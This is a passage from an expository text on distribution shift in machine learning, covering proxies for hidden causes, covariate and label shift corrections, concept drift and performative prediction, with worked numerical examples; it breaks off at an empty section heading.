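A harder test used recordings of three people flying a simulated aircraft from take-off to landing. Pilots respond differently to the same instrument readings when climbing and when landing, so earlier researchers had to divide the flights into stages by hand. The autopilot they trained missed the runway until they added a separate stage for lining up with it. The second version of SPLICE produced an autopilot that could fly a substantial part of the route without being given any stages.

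Finding the contexts in old data doesn't show which one applies today. In their prediction test on the artificial objects, Harries and colleagues used whichever rule had been most accurate on the last five examples, so accuracy dropped sharply at every change until a few outcomes had come in. Outcomes arrive quickly in a simulation, but a bank with two-year loans might not have enough of them to choose the right rule until the recession is over. The method also can't supply a rule for a context that never occurred in the old data.

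### What a proxy adds

A proxy is a measured variable that carries some information about a hidden one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest a patient's place of residence as a proxy for income. The lender's proxy could be the local unemployment figure at the time of each application. We return to the simpler example, in which recessions don't affect incomes, and assume this figure is "high" in 90% of recession cases and 10% of expansion cases.

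The proxy helps even as an ordinary extra feature. In the training data, applicants with irregular incomes default 19% of the time when unemployment is high and 8.3% of the time when it is low. When recessions make up half of the cases, these rates still rise, to 27.8% and 10.2%, because the proxy is sometimes wrong. But a lender with a 12% limit now makes the same decisions in both periods, and they are the right ones given what it has measured. Reddy and colleagues also found in simulations that prediction error fell as they added more proxies. They argue, without a proof, that no finite set of features can remove the ambiguity completely.

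A proxy can also be used to calculate the new default rate before any new loan has defaulted. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this is possible under certain conditions if the training data come from several places. Say the lender has records from two regions, where recessions made up 10% and 30% of cases, though the lender doesn't know that. Among applicants with irregular incomes, it finds:

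| | High unemployment | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 18% | 10.2% |
| Region B | 34% | 14.6% |
| New applicants | 50% | not yet known |

Both columns rise linearly with the share of recession cases, so plotting one against the other also gives a straight line, which two regions are enough to determine. From A to B, high unemployment rises by 16 points and default by 4.4 points, or 0.275 points of default per point of high unemployment. The new applicants are 32 points above A, so their predicted default rate is 10.2% + 32 × 0.275% = 19%, which is correct. The lender can calculate this without identifying recessions or knowing how often the proxy is wrong.

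A more obvious calculation is to average region A's default rates at high and low unemployment, 19% and 8.3%, in the new proportions. This gives only 13.6%, which is too low because each rate is a mixture of recession and expansion, and the mixtures have changed.

The method of Tsai and colleagues requires at least as many training regions, and as many distinct values of the proxy, as there are hidden values. Each hidden value must also have the same consequences everywhere, and every hidden value in the new cases must have occurred in training. If a financial crisis were worse than anything in regions A and B, the new default rate would not fall on the line. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of regions is enough in general, although the method still worked well in experiments with a continuous hidden variable and only two training sources. *Transferring Causal Effects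 using Proxies* proves a related result, that researchers with data from several places can work out a treatment's effect in a new place from proxy measurements there.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method doesn't need proxy measurements in the new place, but its training records must include both a proxy and a concept. A concept is their term for a variable, such as a doctor's summary, that accounts for the whole link between features and outcome among patients with the same hidden value.

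All of these results require a proxy that distinguishes the hidden values. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who rates drones from several manufacturers but gives some drones of different quality the same rating because the differences are too subtle to notice. Several prediction rules may then fit the data equally well. The authors prove that one can still recover a single rule if the manufacturers differ enough in their mix of the quality levels the expert can distinguish. The differences the expert misses must also not affect the drones' performance beyond what the ratings capture, which nobody can check directly because the true quality levels are hidden.

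## Change in the objects

The mix of objects can change even when the features are accurate, no hidden cause has shifted, and P(Y|X) is the same everywhere. This is called covariate shift, and it happens, for example, when a bank starts lending to students or a hospital opens in a town with an older population. The best possible rule stays the same, but a learned model can still do worse, because the best rule within a limited family of models can change and some of the new objects may be of a kind that was rare in the training data.

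### A straight line through a curve

A hospital uses only age group to predict how many days patients take to recover from an operation. The model is a straight line, so it has to add the same number of days from young to middle-aged as from middle-aged to old. The true average recovery times don't follow a straight line.

| Age group | True average | Share of source | Line fitted to source | Share of target | Line fitted to target |
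|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20 days | 50% | 18 | 10% | 10 |
| Middle-aged | 30 days | 40% | 35 | 40% | 35 |
| Old | 62 days | 10% | 52 | 50% | 60 |

The line fitted to the source is off by only 2 days for young patients, who are common in the source, but by 10 days for old patients, who are rare there. Excluding the spread among patients of the same age, its squared error averages 22 on source patients and 60.4 on target patients. A line fitted to the target would reduce the target error to 22.

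A model with a separate average for each age group has no error of this kind at either hospital, but it must estimate the average for old patients from a tenth of the records. With 1,000 records and a standard deviation of 10 days within each group, its expected estimation error is 0.30 on the source and 0.62 on the target. More source records would reduce both figures, but not the extra 38.4 from using the wrong line.

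If the new hospital also treats children, neither model is much use. The separate averages don't include one for children, and the line predicts that children recover in one day. A formula that was correct at every age would work for children, but records of adults can't show that a formula is correct for children.

### When ordinary fitting is enough

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a model: choose the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. (Least squares is the special case for normally distributed outcome noise.) Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that under certain conditions, maximum likelihood on the source data alone is as good as any method can be on the target, up to a constant factor. With n source records, the avoidable error is of the order of

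Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information on source and target, which measures how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters. The inverse of I_S describes the uncertainty that the source data leave in the parameters, and I_T describes how much that uncertainty matters on the target. For the model with three separate averages, the trace is the sum of each group's target share divided by its source share: 0.1/0.5 + 0.4/0.4 + 0.5/0.1 = 6.2. Without a shift it would be 3, which is why the estimation error roughly doubled.

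The main condition is that the model is well-specified, meaning that the true P(Y|X) is one of the rules the model can represent. The source data must also carry information about every parameter, the loss must be smooth and normally have a single minimum, and there must be enough records. For linear regression with d features, the proof requires on the order of d records when the average of the features shifts slightly, and up to d³ when it shifts a lot. The target density may be any multiple of the source density, which earlier theory often ruled out.

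Ge and colleagues argue that the result suits modern practice because large models are expressive enough to be roughly well-specified. That is plausible, but the theorem covers models with a fixed number of parameters and many more records than parameters. They also cite Ma and colleagues, who show that ordinary fitting can do worse than the best method in some more flexible model families. For misspecified models, like the line above, Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data, while a weighted version finds the right one.

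### Weighting the old records

The weights come from rewriting the expected error on the target. Let L(x) be the average loss of a rule on objects with features x. Under covariate shift L(x) is the same on source and target, so

R_T(f) = Σ p_T(x) L(x) = Σ p_S(x) [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] L(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the source that weights each record by w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), the target density divided by the source density. This method is called importance weighting. In the hospital example, the weights are 0.2 for the young, 1 for the middle-aged and 5 for the old. Fitting a line to the weighted source records gives the last column of the table and requires no outcomes from the new hospital. The same weights can also be used to estimate an existing rule's error on the target.

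With many features, estimating two densities is hard, but only their ratio matters, and a classifier can estimate that. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook, gives the recipe: *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) pools source and target records, labels each by where it came from, and trains a logistic regression to tell them apart. Let π(x) be the estimated probability that a record with features x is from the target. By Bayes' rule, π(x)/(1 − π(x)) equals n_T p_T(x) / [n_S p_S(x)], where n_S and n_T are the numbers of records. So

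w(x) = (n_S/n_T) × π(x)/(1 − π(x)).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 source records and 100 of 200 unlabelled target records are from young people. Among the young, 100 of the 1,000 pooled records come from the target, so the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 5, the ratio of source to target records, gives a weight of 0.556. Among the old, 100 of the 200 pooled records come from the target, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the weight is 5.

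Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) objected in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that nobody had shown weights from such a classifier to be correct. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) has since proved a guarantee for such weights if the user cuts off extreme values.

### What the weights cost

Half of the total weight in this example rests on 100 old people. The effective sample size measures the loss of information:

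n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Here the weights sum to 900 × 0.556 + 100 × 5 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 = 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778 = 360. If outcomes vary equally in both age groups, these 1,000 records estimate an average over the target population about as precisely as 360 records drawn from that population would. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, the effective sample size equals the full sample size when all weights are equal and drops towards 1 when one weight dominates. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were old, the effective sample size would be about 40.

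A large effective sample size doesn't show that the weights are adequate. If the source has no old people, every source record has the same weight and the formula gives 1,000. Old people should have infinite weight, but the source has no record to apply it to.

Many small shifts can be as harmful as one large shift. Suppose ten independent features are normally distributed and the mean of each moves by one standard deviation. The effective sample size is then n/e¹⁰ for large n, so a million records are only as informative as about 45. But if the outcome is a linear function of those features, the formula of Ge and colleagues gives a trace of 20 instead of 10, so unweighted regression has only twice the estimation error it would have without a shift.

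Weighting therefore wastes data when the model is correct. In the hospital example, if the true averages lay on a line, weighting would raise the trace from 3.5 to 5.2, and the hospital would need about 50% more records for the same accuracy. If the model instead fits a separate average for each of the three groups, weighting has no effect, because it multiplies every record in a group by the same number.

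A compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the exponent as a trade-off between the extent of the correction and the extra variance from large weights. With an exponent of one half, the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 800, but old people account for a quarter of the total weight instead of the correct half. The paper averages models with different exponents, because choosing a single one ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is best.

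### When the outcome becomes rarer

In label shift, a disease might become less common while P(X|Y), the pattern of symptoms among sick and healthy patients, stays the same. Bayes' rule in the form of odds is

P(sick|X)/P(healthy|X) = [P(X|sick)/P(X|healthy)] × [P(sick)/P(healthy)].

Label shift leaves the first factor on the right unchanged and alters only the second, the prior odds. So

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

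Suppose a model learned from data in which 10% of patients were sick, and that it is calibrated, so half of the patients with a score of 50% were sick. In a new clinic, only 2% of patients are sick. The prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/49, which multiplies each patient's odds of being sick by 9/49. For a patient who scores 50%, the odds fall from 1 to about 0.184, a probability of about 16%. A patient at the new clinic would need an old score of about 84% to have an even chance of being sick. This correction doesn't change the ranking of patients or require retraining the model.

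The clinic needs to know that the new rate is 2%. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that covariate shift and label shift differ in this respect. Unlabelled data show the new P(X) directly, but the new P(Y) is the distribution of outcomes that nobody has recorded yet.

### Estimating the new rate from unlabelled patients

The share of patients the old model flags as sick can be far from the share who are sick. Suppose it flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 2% of patients are sick, it flags 0.8 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.4% of all patients, more than five times the true rate.

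The same arithmetic can be run backwards. Whether the model flags a patient depends only on X, so under label shift the figures of 80% and 10% also hold at the new clinic. If q is the unknown rate of disease there,

share flagged = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), so q = (share flagged − 0.1)/0.7.

With 11.4% flagged, q is 2%. Epidemiologists used this correction in the 1960s, and Lipton and colleagues extended it to modern classifiers with any number of classes. Their method has one equation for each class the model can predict. The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for objects of each true class. One measures this matrix on held-out source data, then solves the equations for the new class proportions.

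Besides label shift, the method requires that the training data contain every class found in the target and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two classes, the second condition means that the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. The method still works if the model is biased or badly calibrated, but a weak model needs far more data. With 1,000 unlabelled patients and a true rate of 2%, the model above gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points from sampling those patients. For a model that flags 30% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, the standard error is almost 13 points, because the method divides by the difference between the two flag rates, which is 0.1 instead of 0.7.

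With more than two classes, estimating class proportions from unlabelled data can also fail because one class's feature distribution is a mixture of the others'. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) models the target as a mixture of the classes' feature distributions and requires these to be linearly independent. If the features of flu patients had the same distribution as those of an equal mixture of cold and pneumonia patients, no amount of unlabelled data would show whether flu had become more common.

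Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2002 that uses the scores themselves. It starts with a guess at the new rate, corrects every target score by the odds formula, averages the corrected scores to get the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes this as maximum likelihood with the model's scores in place of the true probabilities, so it depends on the scores being calibrated, unlike the confusion matrix method.

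### Symptoms, risk factors and a harmless cold

Moreno-Torres and colleagues would choose between the two assumptions by the direction of causation. Much depends on this choice. Suppose a model with the same rates as before flags patients on a single feature, and the share it flags rises from 17% to 31%. Three events could explain the rise. If the feature is a cough caused by the disease, the disease may have become more common. If the feature is smoking, which causes the disease, the clinic may have attracted more smokers. Or a harmless cold may be making healthy people cough.

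| | Training data | More disease | More smokers | Harmless cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 17% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 47% | 77% | 47% | 26% |
| Unflagged patients who are sick | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| All patients who are sick | 10% | 30% | 16% | 10% |
| Error rate of the flag | 11% | 13% | 18% | 25% |

The label shift assumption holds in the first case and the covariate shift assumption holds in the second. Neither holds in the third, because the cold changes both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X): more healthy people cough, and a cough is weaker evidence of disease. A clinic that assumed label shift would estimate that 30% of its patients were sick when the true figure was still 10%.

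Both assumptions also fail when a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, as the economy did for the lender. They can fail without a hidden variable too, if the features include both a cause and a symptom of the outcome. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives the example of age, symptoms and disease. Suppose half of the patients are old, and the disease rate rises from 10% to 40% among the old but stays at 10% among the young. Sick patients are now older on average, so P(X|Y) has changed. An old patient with a cough is also more likely to be sick than before, so P(Y|X) has changed too.

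The confusion matrix still gives the right overall rate here, 25%, since age doesn't affect how often the disease causes a cough. But the odds correction then assigns every coughing patient a 73% chance of being sick, when the true chance is 47% for the young and 84% for the old. Estimating the new rate and correcting the odds within each age group fixes this, as long as P(symptoms | age, disease) is stable. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) studies a broader kind of shift, sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a few features may change together.

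### Can anyone check the assumption?

The clinic has the same training data and the same unlabelled patients in all three cases, so a critic can object that the corrections rest on an assumption the data cannot confirm. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a general form of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Even someone who knew the source distribution and the target P(X) perfectly could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without a further assumption that uniquely determined the target P(Y|X). They also give an example that fits both label shift and covariate shift, in which any method that estimates the error correctly under one kind of shift gets it wrong under the other.

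The objection is correct, but it applies less to label shift than to covariate shift. Label shift implies that the new P(X) is a mixture of the old distributions for sick and healthy patients, which data can disprove. If the model flagged only 5% of patients, label shift could not be the explanation, because the model would then flag 10% even at a clinic with no disease. With more features, the mixture can fail to fit in more ways. Lipton and colleagues propose a test of this kind, which reweights the source records by the estimated class ratios and compares their features with those of the target. Passing the test proves little, since a result of 31% flagged would pass in all three cases. Covariate shift has no comparable test, because it allows any new mix of the objects in the source.

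Choosing between these explanations requires either background knowledge, which *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) calls critical for this reason, or a few labels. A doctor who knows that a cold is going around can rule out the label shift correction without any statistics. Otherwise, the clinic could examine 50 flagged patients. The share who are sick would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 77%, 47% and 26% apart. This takes much less work than collecting a new training set, but it can only distinguish between explanations that someone has thought of.

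### Weighting in large neural networks

Weights change a straight line because the line cannot fit every record, so reducing the error on some records increases it on others. A large neural network can often classify all of its training examples correctly, so there may be no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photos, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many photos the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

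Theory for simpler models suggests why. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training continues to raise the network's confidence after every example is on the correct side of the boundary, and the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. In linear models, the boundary approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their importance weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang and Chatterji, 2021) traces the problem to the loss, not the size of the model. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as confidence grows, and the paper shows that the weights still affect the final model when the loss shrinks more slowly.

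Stopping early is a simpler remedy. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without loss weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With them, it had improved on all four about equally by step 70. Their simplified mathematical model behaves the same way, and in that model weighting doesn't change where training ends. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters also preserves some of the effect of weighting, but the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, and it is unclear how to choose that size.

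Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer, which has few enough parameters that it usually can't fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights work there but should be larger than the usual ratio of class sizes. Their aim is equal error rates in both classes. If a share p of the examples is in the rare class, r = (1 − p)/p is the usual weight, and δ is the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples, the best weight for their idealised data is

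r + (r − 1) × δ/(2p − δ).

With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight that makes the error rates equal is 7 instead of 4. Once δ exceeds 2p, no weight makes them equal. Tests on celebrity photos followed the predicted pattern, in which fewer examples require a larger weight.

The newest methods estimate the weights from what the network has learned instead of from the raw features, which avoids some of the problems of having many features. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, update the weights throughout training so that the network's weighted losses on training examples match its losses on a small set of labelled target examples. Their version performs at least as well as an earlier one and trains much faster. Because it uses target labels, it needs neither the covariate shift nor the label shift assumption.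 *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (October 2026) uses no target labels. Its method first learns a compact representation, then estimates the density ratio in that representation. It had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. The paper's error bounds include a term for information that the representation loses.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reweighted the tasks used to train models that learn from examples in their input. The reweighting helped a little when the shift was large and the training tasks included many extreme ones, and hardly at all otherwise.

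Label shift often doesn't require weighted training. The odds correction adjusts the scores after training, so it works for a network of any size whose scores are calibrated.

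## Change in the dependence itself

When only the mix of objects changes, the best possible rule stays the same. But a drug may cure fewer patients than it used to, even though the same kinds of patients take it and doctors record everything as before. The best rule for predicting recovery is then a different rule. This is concept drift. Write P_t(Y|X) for the dependence at time t. Concept drift occurs between times t and u if

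P_t(Y|X = x) ≠ P_u(Y|X = x)

for some features x that occur at both times.

Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, measure the size of the change by averaging it over the features:

drift = Σ_x ½[P_t(x) + P_u(x)] × ½ Σ_y |P_t(y|x) − P_u(y|x)|.

With two possible outcomes, the second factor is the change in the probability of either one. Suppose the cure rate falls from 80% to 60% among adults and doesn't change among children. If adults make up 70% of patients at first and 50% later, their average share is 0.6, and the drift is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

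### Four courses of change

Lu and colleagues and Barboza and colleagues both distinguish four courses that drift can take. If a drug's cure rate falls from 80% to 60% over a year, the change might be:

- sudden, with a rate of 80% until the end of June and 60% from July;
- incremental, with the rate falling a little every month;
- gradual, with the old and new dependence existing side by side for a while, for example because a new factory's batches cure only 60% and slowly replace the old factory's;
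- recurring, if the hospital later goes back to the old factory and the 80% rate returns.

Halfway through the year, the average cure rate is 70% in both the incremental and the gradual version. A forecast of 70% is then right for every patient in the incremental version but wrong for every patient in the gradual one. Only someone who knows which patients received which batch can tell the two versions apart.

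Read and Žliobaitė say that very little research shows which kinds of drift occur in practice. Webb and colleagues found one sudden change in Australian electricity records. Victoria's price, its demand and the power transferred between states are constant in the records until 2 May 1997, when a trial of a national market began, and all three vary from that day. Most of the change they measured was in the features, so the case illustrates sudden change better than it illustrates concept drift.

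### Seasons

Suppose that every year, 40% of patients with a fever have flu in January and 5% in July. For a model whose only feature is the fever, P_t(Y|X) rises and falls each year, which is recurring concept drift. If the month is also a feature, P_t(Y|X) stays the same from year to year and there is no drift. So whether there is drift depends on which features the model has. Read and Žliobaitė's stricter definition doesn't count seasonal change as drift in either case, but a model without the month makes the same errors under both definitions.

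How much change appears also depends on the length of the periods compared, since January differs from July but one whole year may be much like the next. Webb and colleagues saw this in flight records, where the distribution of the features changed a lot from Friday to Saturday and again from Saturday to Sunday, but hardly differed between the first two whole weeks. Later weeks did differ from one another, perhaps because of the weather or public holidays.

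Adding the month as an input only helps if the training data cover the whole cycle. A model trained on records from January to June has no rate for July. A flu season that starts two months early is drift even when the model has the month as an input.

### Five causal kinds of change

Barboza and colleagues distinguish five kinds of drift according to what has changed in a structural causal model. Such a model lists the direct causes of each variable and gives a function, called a mechanism, that determines the variable's value from those causes and random noise.

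| Kind | What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | How common the values of a variable without causes in the model are | A hospital's patients become older | All mechanisms |
| Endogenous | The mechanism of a variable other than the outcome | Doctors start giving old patients higher doses | The outcome's probability given all its direct causes |
| Target | The mechanism of the outcome | The same dose cures fewer patients | The distribution of the features, if the outcome affects none of them |
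| Confounder | How common the values of a shared cause of feature and outcome are | Patients arrive more severely ill | The treatment's effect at each level of severity |
| Structural | Which variables cause which | A new tax starts to affect demand | The mechanisms of variables that keep the same causes |

Endogenous drift can make a model wrong or leave it correct, depending on which features the model uses. Suppose 80% of patients recover on a high dose and 50% on a low one, whatever their age. If 20% of old patients get the high dose and the rest get the low one, 56% of old patients recover. If a new guideline raises the share on the high dose to 70%, their recovery rate rises to 71%. A model fitted before the guideline that uses only age would still predict 56%, while one that uses the dose would remain correct.

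Barboza and colleagues simulated streams of 20,000 cases, with a change every 2,000 cases, to see what each kind looks like in data. As expected, target drift did not change the features but usually reduced a decision tree's accuracy. In one of their three causal models, some features were effects of the outcome, as symptoms are effects of a disease. In that model, target drift hardly reduced accuracy when the relationships were linear, because the tree could predict the outcome from its effects. Accuracy dropped sharply when a change removed the link between the outcome and one of these features.

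Their measure of change in P(Y|X) also rose under exogenous drift, even though that kind of drift leaves every mechanism intact. The measure compares logistic regressions fitted to different stretches of data. A simple model's best fit can change when the mix of objects changes, as the straight line did for recovery times, and this may account for part of the rise. Barboza and colleagues warn that recognisable patterns in a simulation don't mean anyone can identify the cause of a real change from observations alone.

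### The argument that only hidden causes change

Lu and colleagues mention that changes in hidden variables might cause concept drift. One can argue for the stronger claim that such changes cause all concept drift, and that no dependence ever really changes.

1. The outcome means the same thing throughout.
2. Some set of causes u, measured or not, fixes the probability of each outcome together with the features.
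3. The laws connecting these causes to the outcome are constant, so P(Y|X,u) never changes.
4. P(Y|X) is the average of P(Y|X,u), weighted by P(u|X).
5. Therefore, if P(Y|X) has changed, P(u|X) must have changed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the lender's recessions fit it perfectly. Other cases fit less well.

Growing drug resistance shows how a change in a hidden variable can look like a change in the dependence itself. Suppose a drug cures 90% of infections with susceptible bacteria and 20% of infections with resistant ones. As resistant infections go from 10% to 50% of the total, the overall cure rate falls from 83% to 55%, although the cure rate for each type stays the same. A laboratory test for resistance would turn the hidden variable into a feature and remove the drift. Barboza and colleagues use a patient's growing resistance to a drug as an example of a changed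 relationship between dose and effect. But if the causal model includes resistance as a variable, the same event is a change in how common resistance is. A new mutation is harder to explain this way. One can say that the drug would always have cured 20% of such infections, but nobody could have learned this before the mutation existed.

A new tax shows this difficulty more clearly. Let demand for a product be 100 − 2 × (price + tax). At a price of $20, people buy 60 units without a tax and 50 with a $5 tax. Barboza and colleagues would say that demand has gained a cause. A defender of the argument would say that the tax was always a cause and used to be zero, but a column of zeros can't show how buyers respond to a tax. If they resented it and reacted twice as strongly as to a price rise, demand would fall to 40, and the old records would look the same. Victoria's electricity price was a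 column of this kind until the market opened.

The premise that the outcome keeps its meaning fails when a diagnosis is redefined. If a medical panel lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose a disease from 140 to 130, someone with a reading of 135 becomes a patient although nothing in their body has changed. The argument still holds if the panel's definition counts as a hidden cause of the diagnosis, but that cause does not affect anyone's health.

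Redefining a feature or an outcome can make a model much worse. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt two commercial models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from their published lists of features and a public set of hospital records. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. For models with one company's features, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.20 over the years. A major cause was the hospital's switch in 2015 to a new edition of the international codes for diagnoses, and retraining without the codes made the drop 0.15 smaller. The codes were features, so the switch changed the meaning of X. In later years the hospital also changed how it took samples for microbiology, which altered the outcome itself by delaying the recorded onset of sepsis.

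If a definition or a law can count as a cause, so can time. If the date t is added to the features, P(Y|X,t) is a single function that never changes, because it includes the dependence that applied on each date. This removes concept drift by definition, but the model still has to predict for dates that are not in its training data. The month is a useful feature because it recurs, but each year occurs only once, so any prediction for a new year relies on a guess about whether the latest rate or the latest trend will continue.

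Anyone can therefore make the argument true by calling whatever changed a hidden cause. The argument is informative only if someone can name and measure that cause, and if the old data include the values it will take in the future.

### Same records, different remedies

Which description is right matters in practice, even when we can't tell from the records. Suppose resistant bacteria have spread in one hospital, as in the example above. In another, all infections are alike, but the drug has become weaker, so every patient's chance of a cure has fallen from 83% to 55%. If each patient takes the drug only once, the two hospitals' records look the same, for the same reason that the lender couldn't separate its average default rate into two. Retraining on recent patients gives a forecast of 55% in both hospitals, which is correct on average.

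Now suppose a second drug cures 70% of all infections. The hospital with the weakened drug should switch everyone to the second drug. The hospital with resistant bacteria can cure 80% of its patients by testing them first, then giving the old drug to the half with susceptible bacteria and the second drug to the rest. It should also keep its old records, because they will be useful again if resistance declines, whereas the other hospital's old records describe a drug that no longer exists.

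Testing a few dozen stored samples for resistance would probably be enough to tell a hospital which situation it is in.

### Predictions that change what they predict

One possible cause of change is the model itself, and the model's owner can always record it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and so invalidates itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the modern theory back to this worry. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. Some predictions make themselves come true. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because a model gives a high risk of default, the extra cost makes default more likely. Others defeat themselves, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app shows as clear. Sometimes people make predictions in order to influence the outcome.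 *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US school districts that predict which pupils will graduate so that they can help those who might not.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this into mathematics. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of features and outcomes that people observe while that model is in use. They assume that the same model always produces the same distribution, so everything that changes does so because of the model. Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected error of model θ on data from D. Two kinds of model are of special interest:

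- A stable point is a model θ_PS that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)). It is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An optimal point is a model θ_PO that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)). Of all models, it has the lowest error once it is in use.

Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a made-up version of this example, half of a video site's users are football fans. If the site showed a match video equally prominently to everyone, 70% of fans and 30% of other users would click on it. But the site shows the video more prominently to users it forecasts are more likely to click. This raises the true chance of a click by a quarter of a percentage point for each point the forecast is above 50%, and lowers it by the same amount for each point below.

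The first model learns the rates of 70% and 30%. Once the site uses it, 75% of fans click. Retraining raises the forecast for fans to 75%, which raises their click rate to 76.25%, and the next retraining raises the forecast to match. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at about 76.7%, where it equals the actual click rate.

| Model in use | Forecast for fans | Fans who click | Squared error |
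|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable point | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal point | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

(The figures for other users mirror those for fans: at the optimal point the forecast is 10% and 20% click.)

The optimal model is wrong about both groups, but its exaggerated forecasts push users towards more extreme behaviour, which is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An ordinary test would not select this model, because on data collected while the stable model is in use, its error is 0.197, against 0.179 for the stable model. The optimal model does better only once it has changed users' behaviour. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. A bank that chose its model this way would exaggerate the risk of its riskier borrowers and cause some of them to default.

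Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model. This makes it easy to check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing if it changes. But those data don't show whether a different model would do better in use.

### When retraining settles down

In the video example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to a quarter of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

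εβ/γ < 1,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit, where distance means the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if probability were a pile of earth. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data hold the parameters in place. For the video site, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.25.

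The theorem assumes that each round uses unlimited data and produces the exact best model. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining with finite data gets close to the stable point and stays there if the ratio is below one half and each round has enough cases.

If the response to predictions is too strong, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app shows the probability of a traffic jam on a bridge. If it shows 50% or more, drivers stay away and the bridge is clear. If it shows less, they all come and there is a jam. A model trained after a jam predicts 100%, which keeps the bridge clear, so the next model predicts 0%, and the predictions keep alternating. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this problem, which has no stable point. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 50%, although the bridge is then always clear.

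No forecast is correct in this example only because the drivers' behaviour jumps suddenly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 1950s result, due to Grunberg and Modigliani and to Herbert Simon, that some published forecast will come true whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. If the number of drivers fell smoothly as the forecast rose, there would be a correct forecast. But if the response were steep, retraining could still overshoot that forecast by more each time.

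Even when retraining settles down, the resulting model may be poor. Another theorem of Perdomo and colleagues shows that when the data respond only weakly to the model, every stable point is close to every optimal one. This can fail badly when the response is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which, for values of εβ/γ between one half and 1, retraining reliably converges to the model that has the highest error of any model when put into use.

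### A clinical model and its own success

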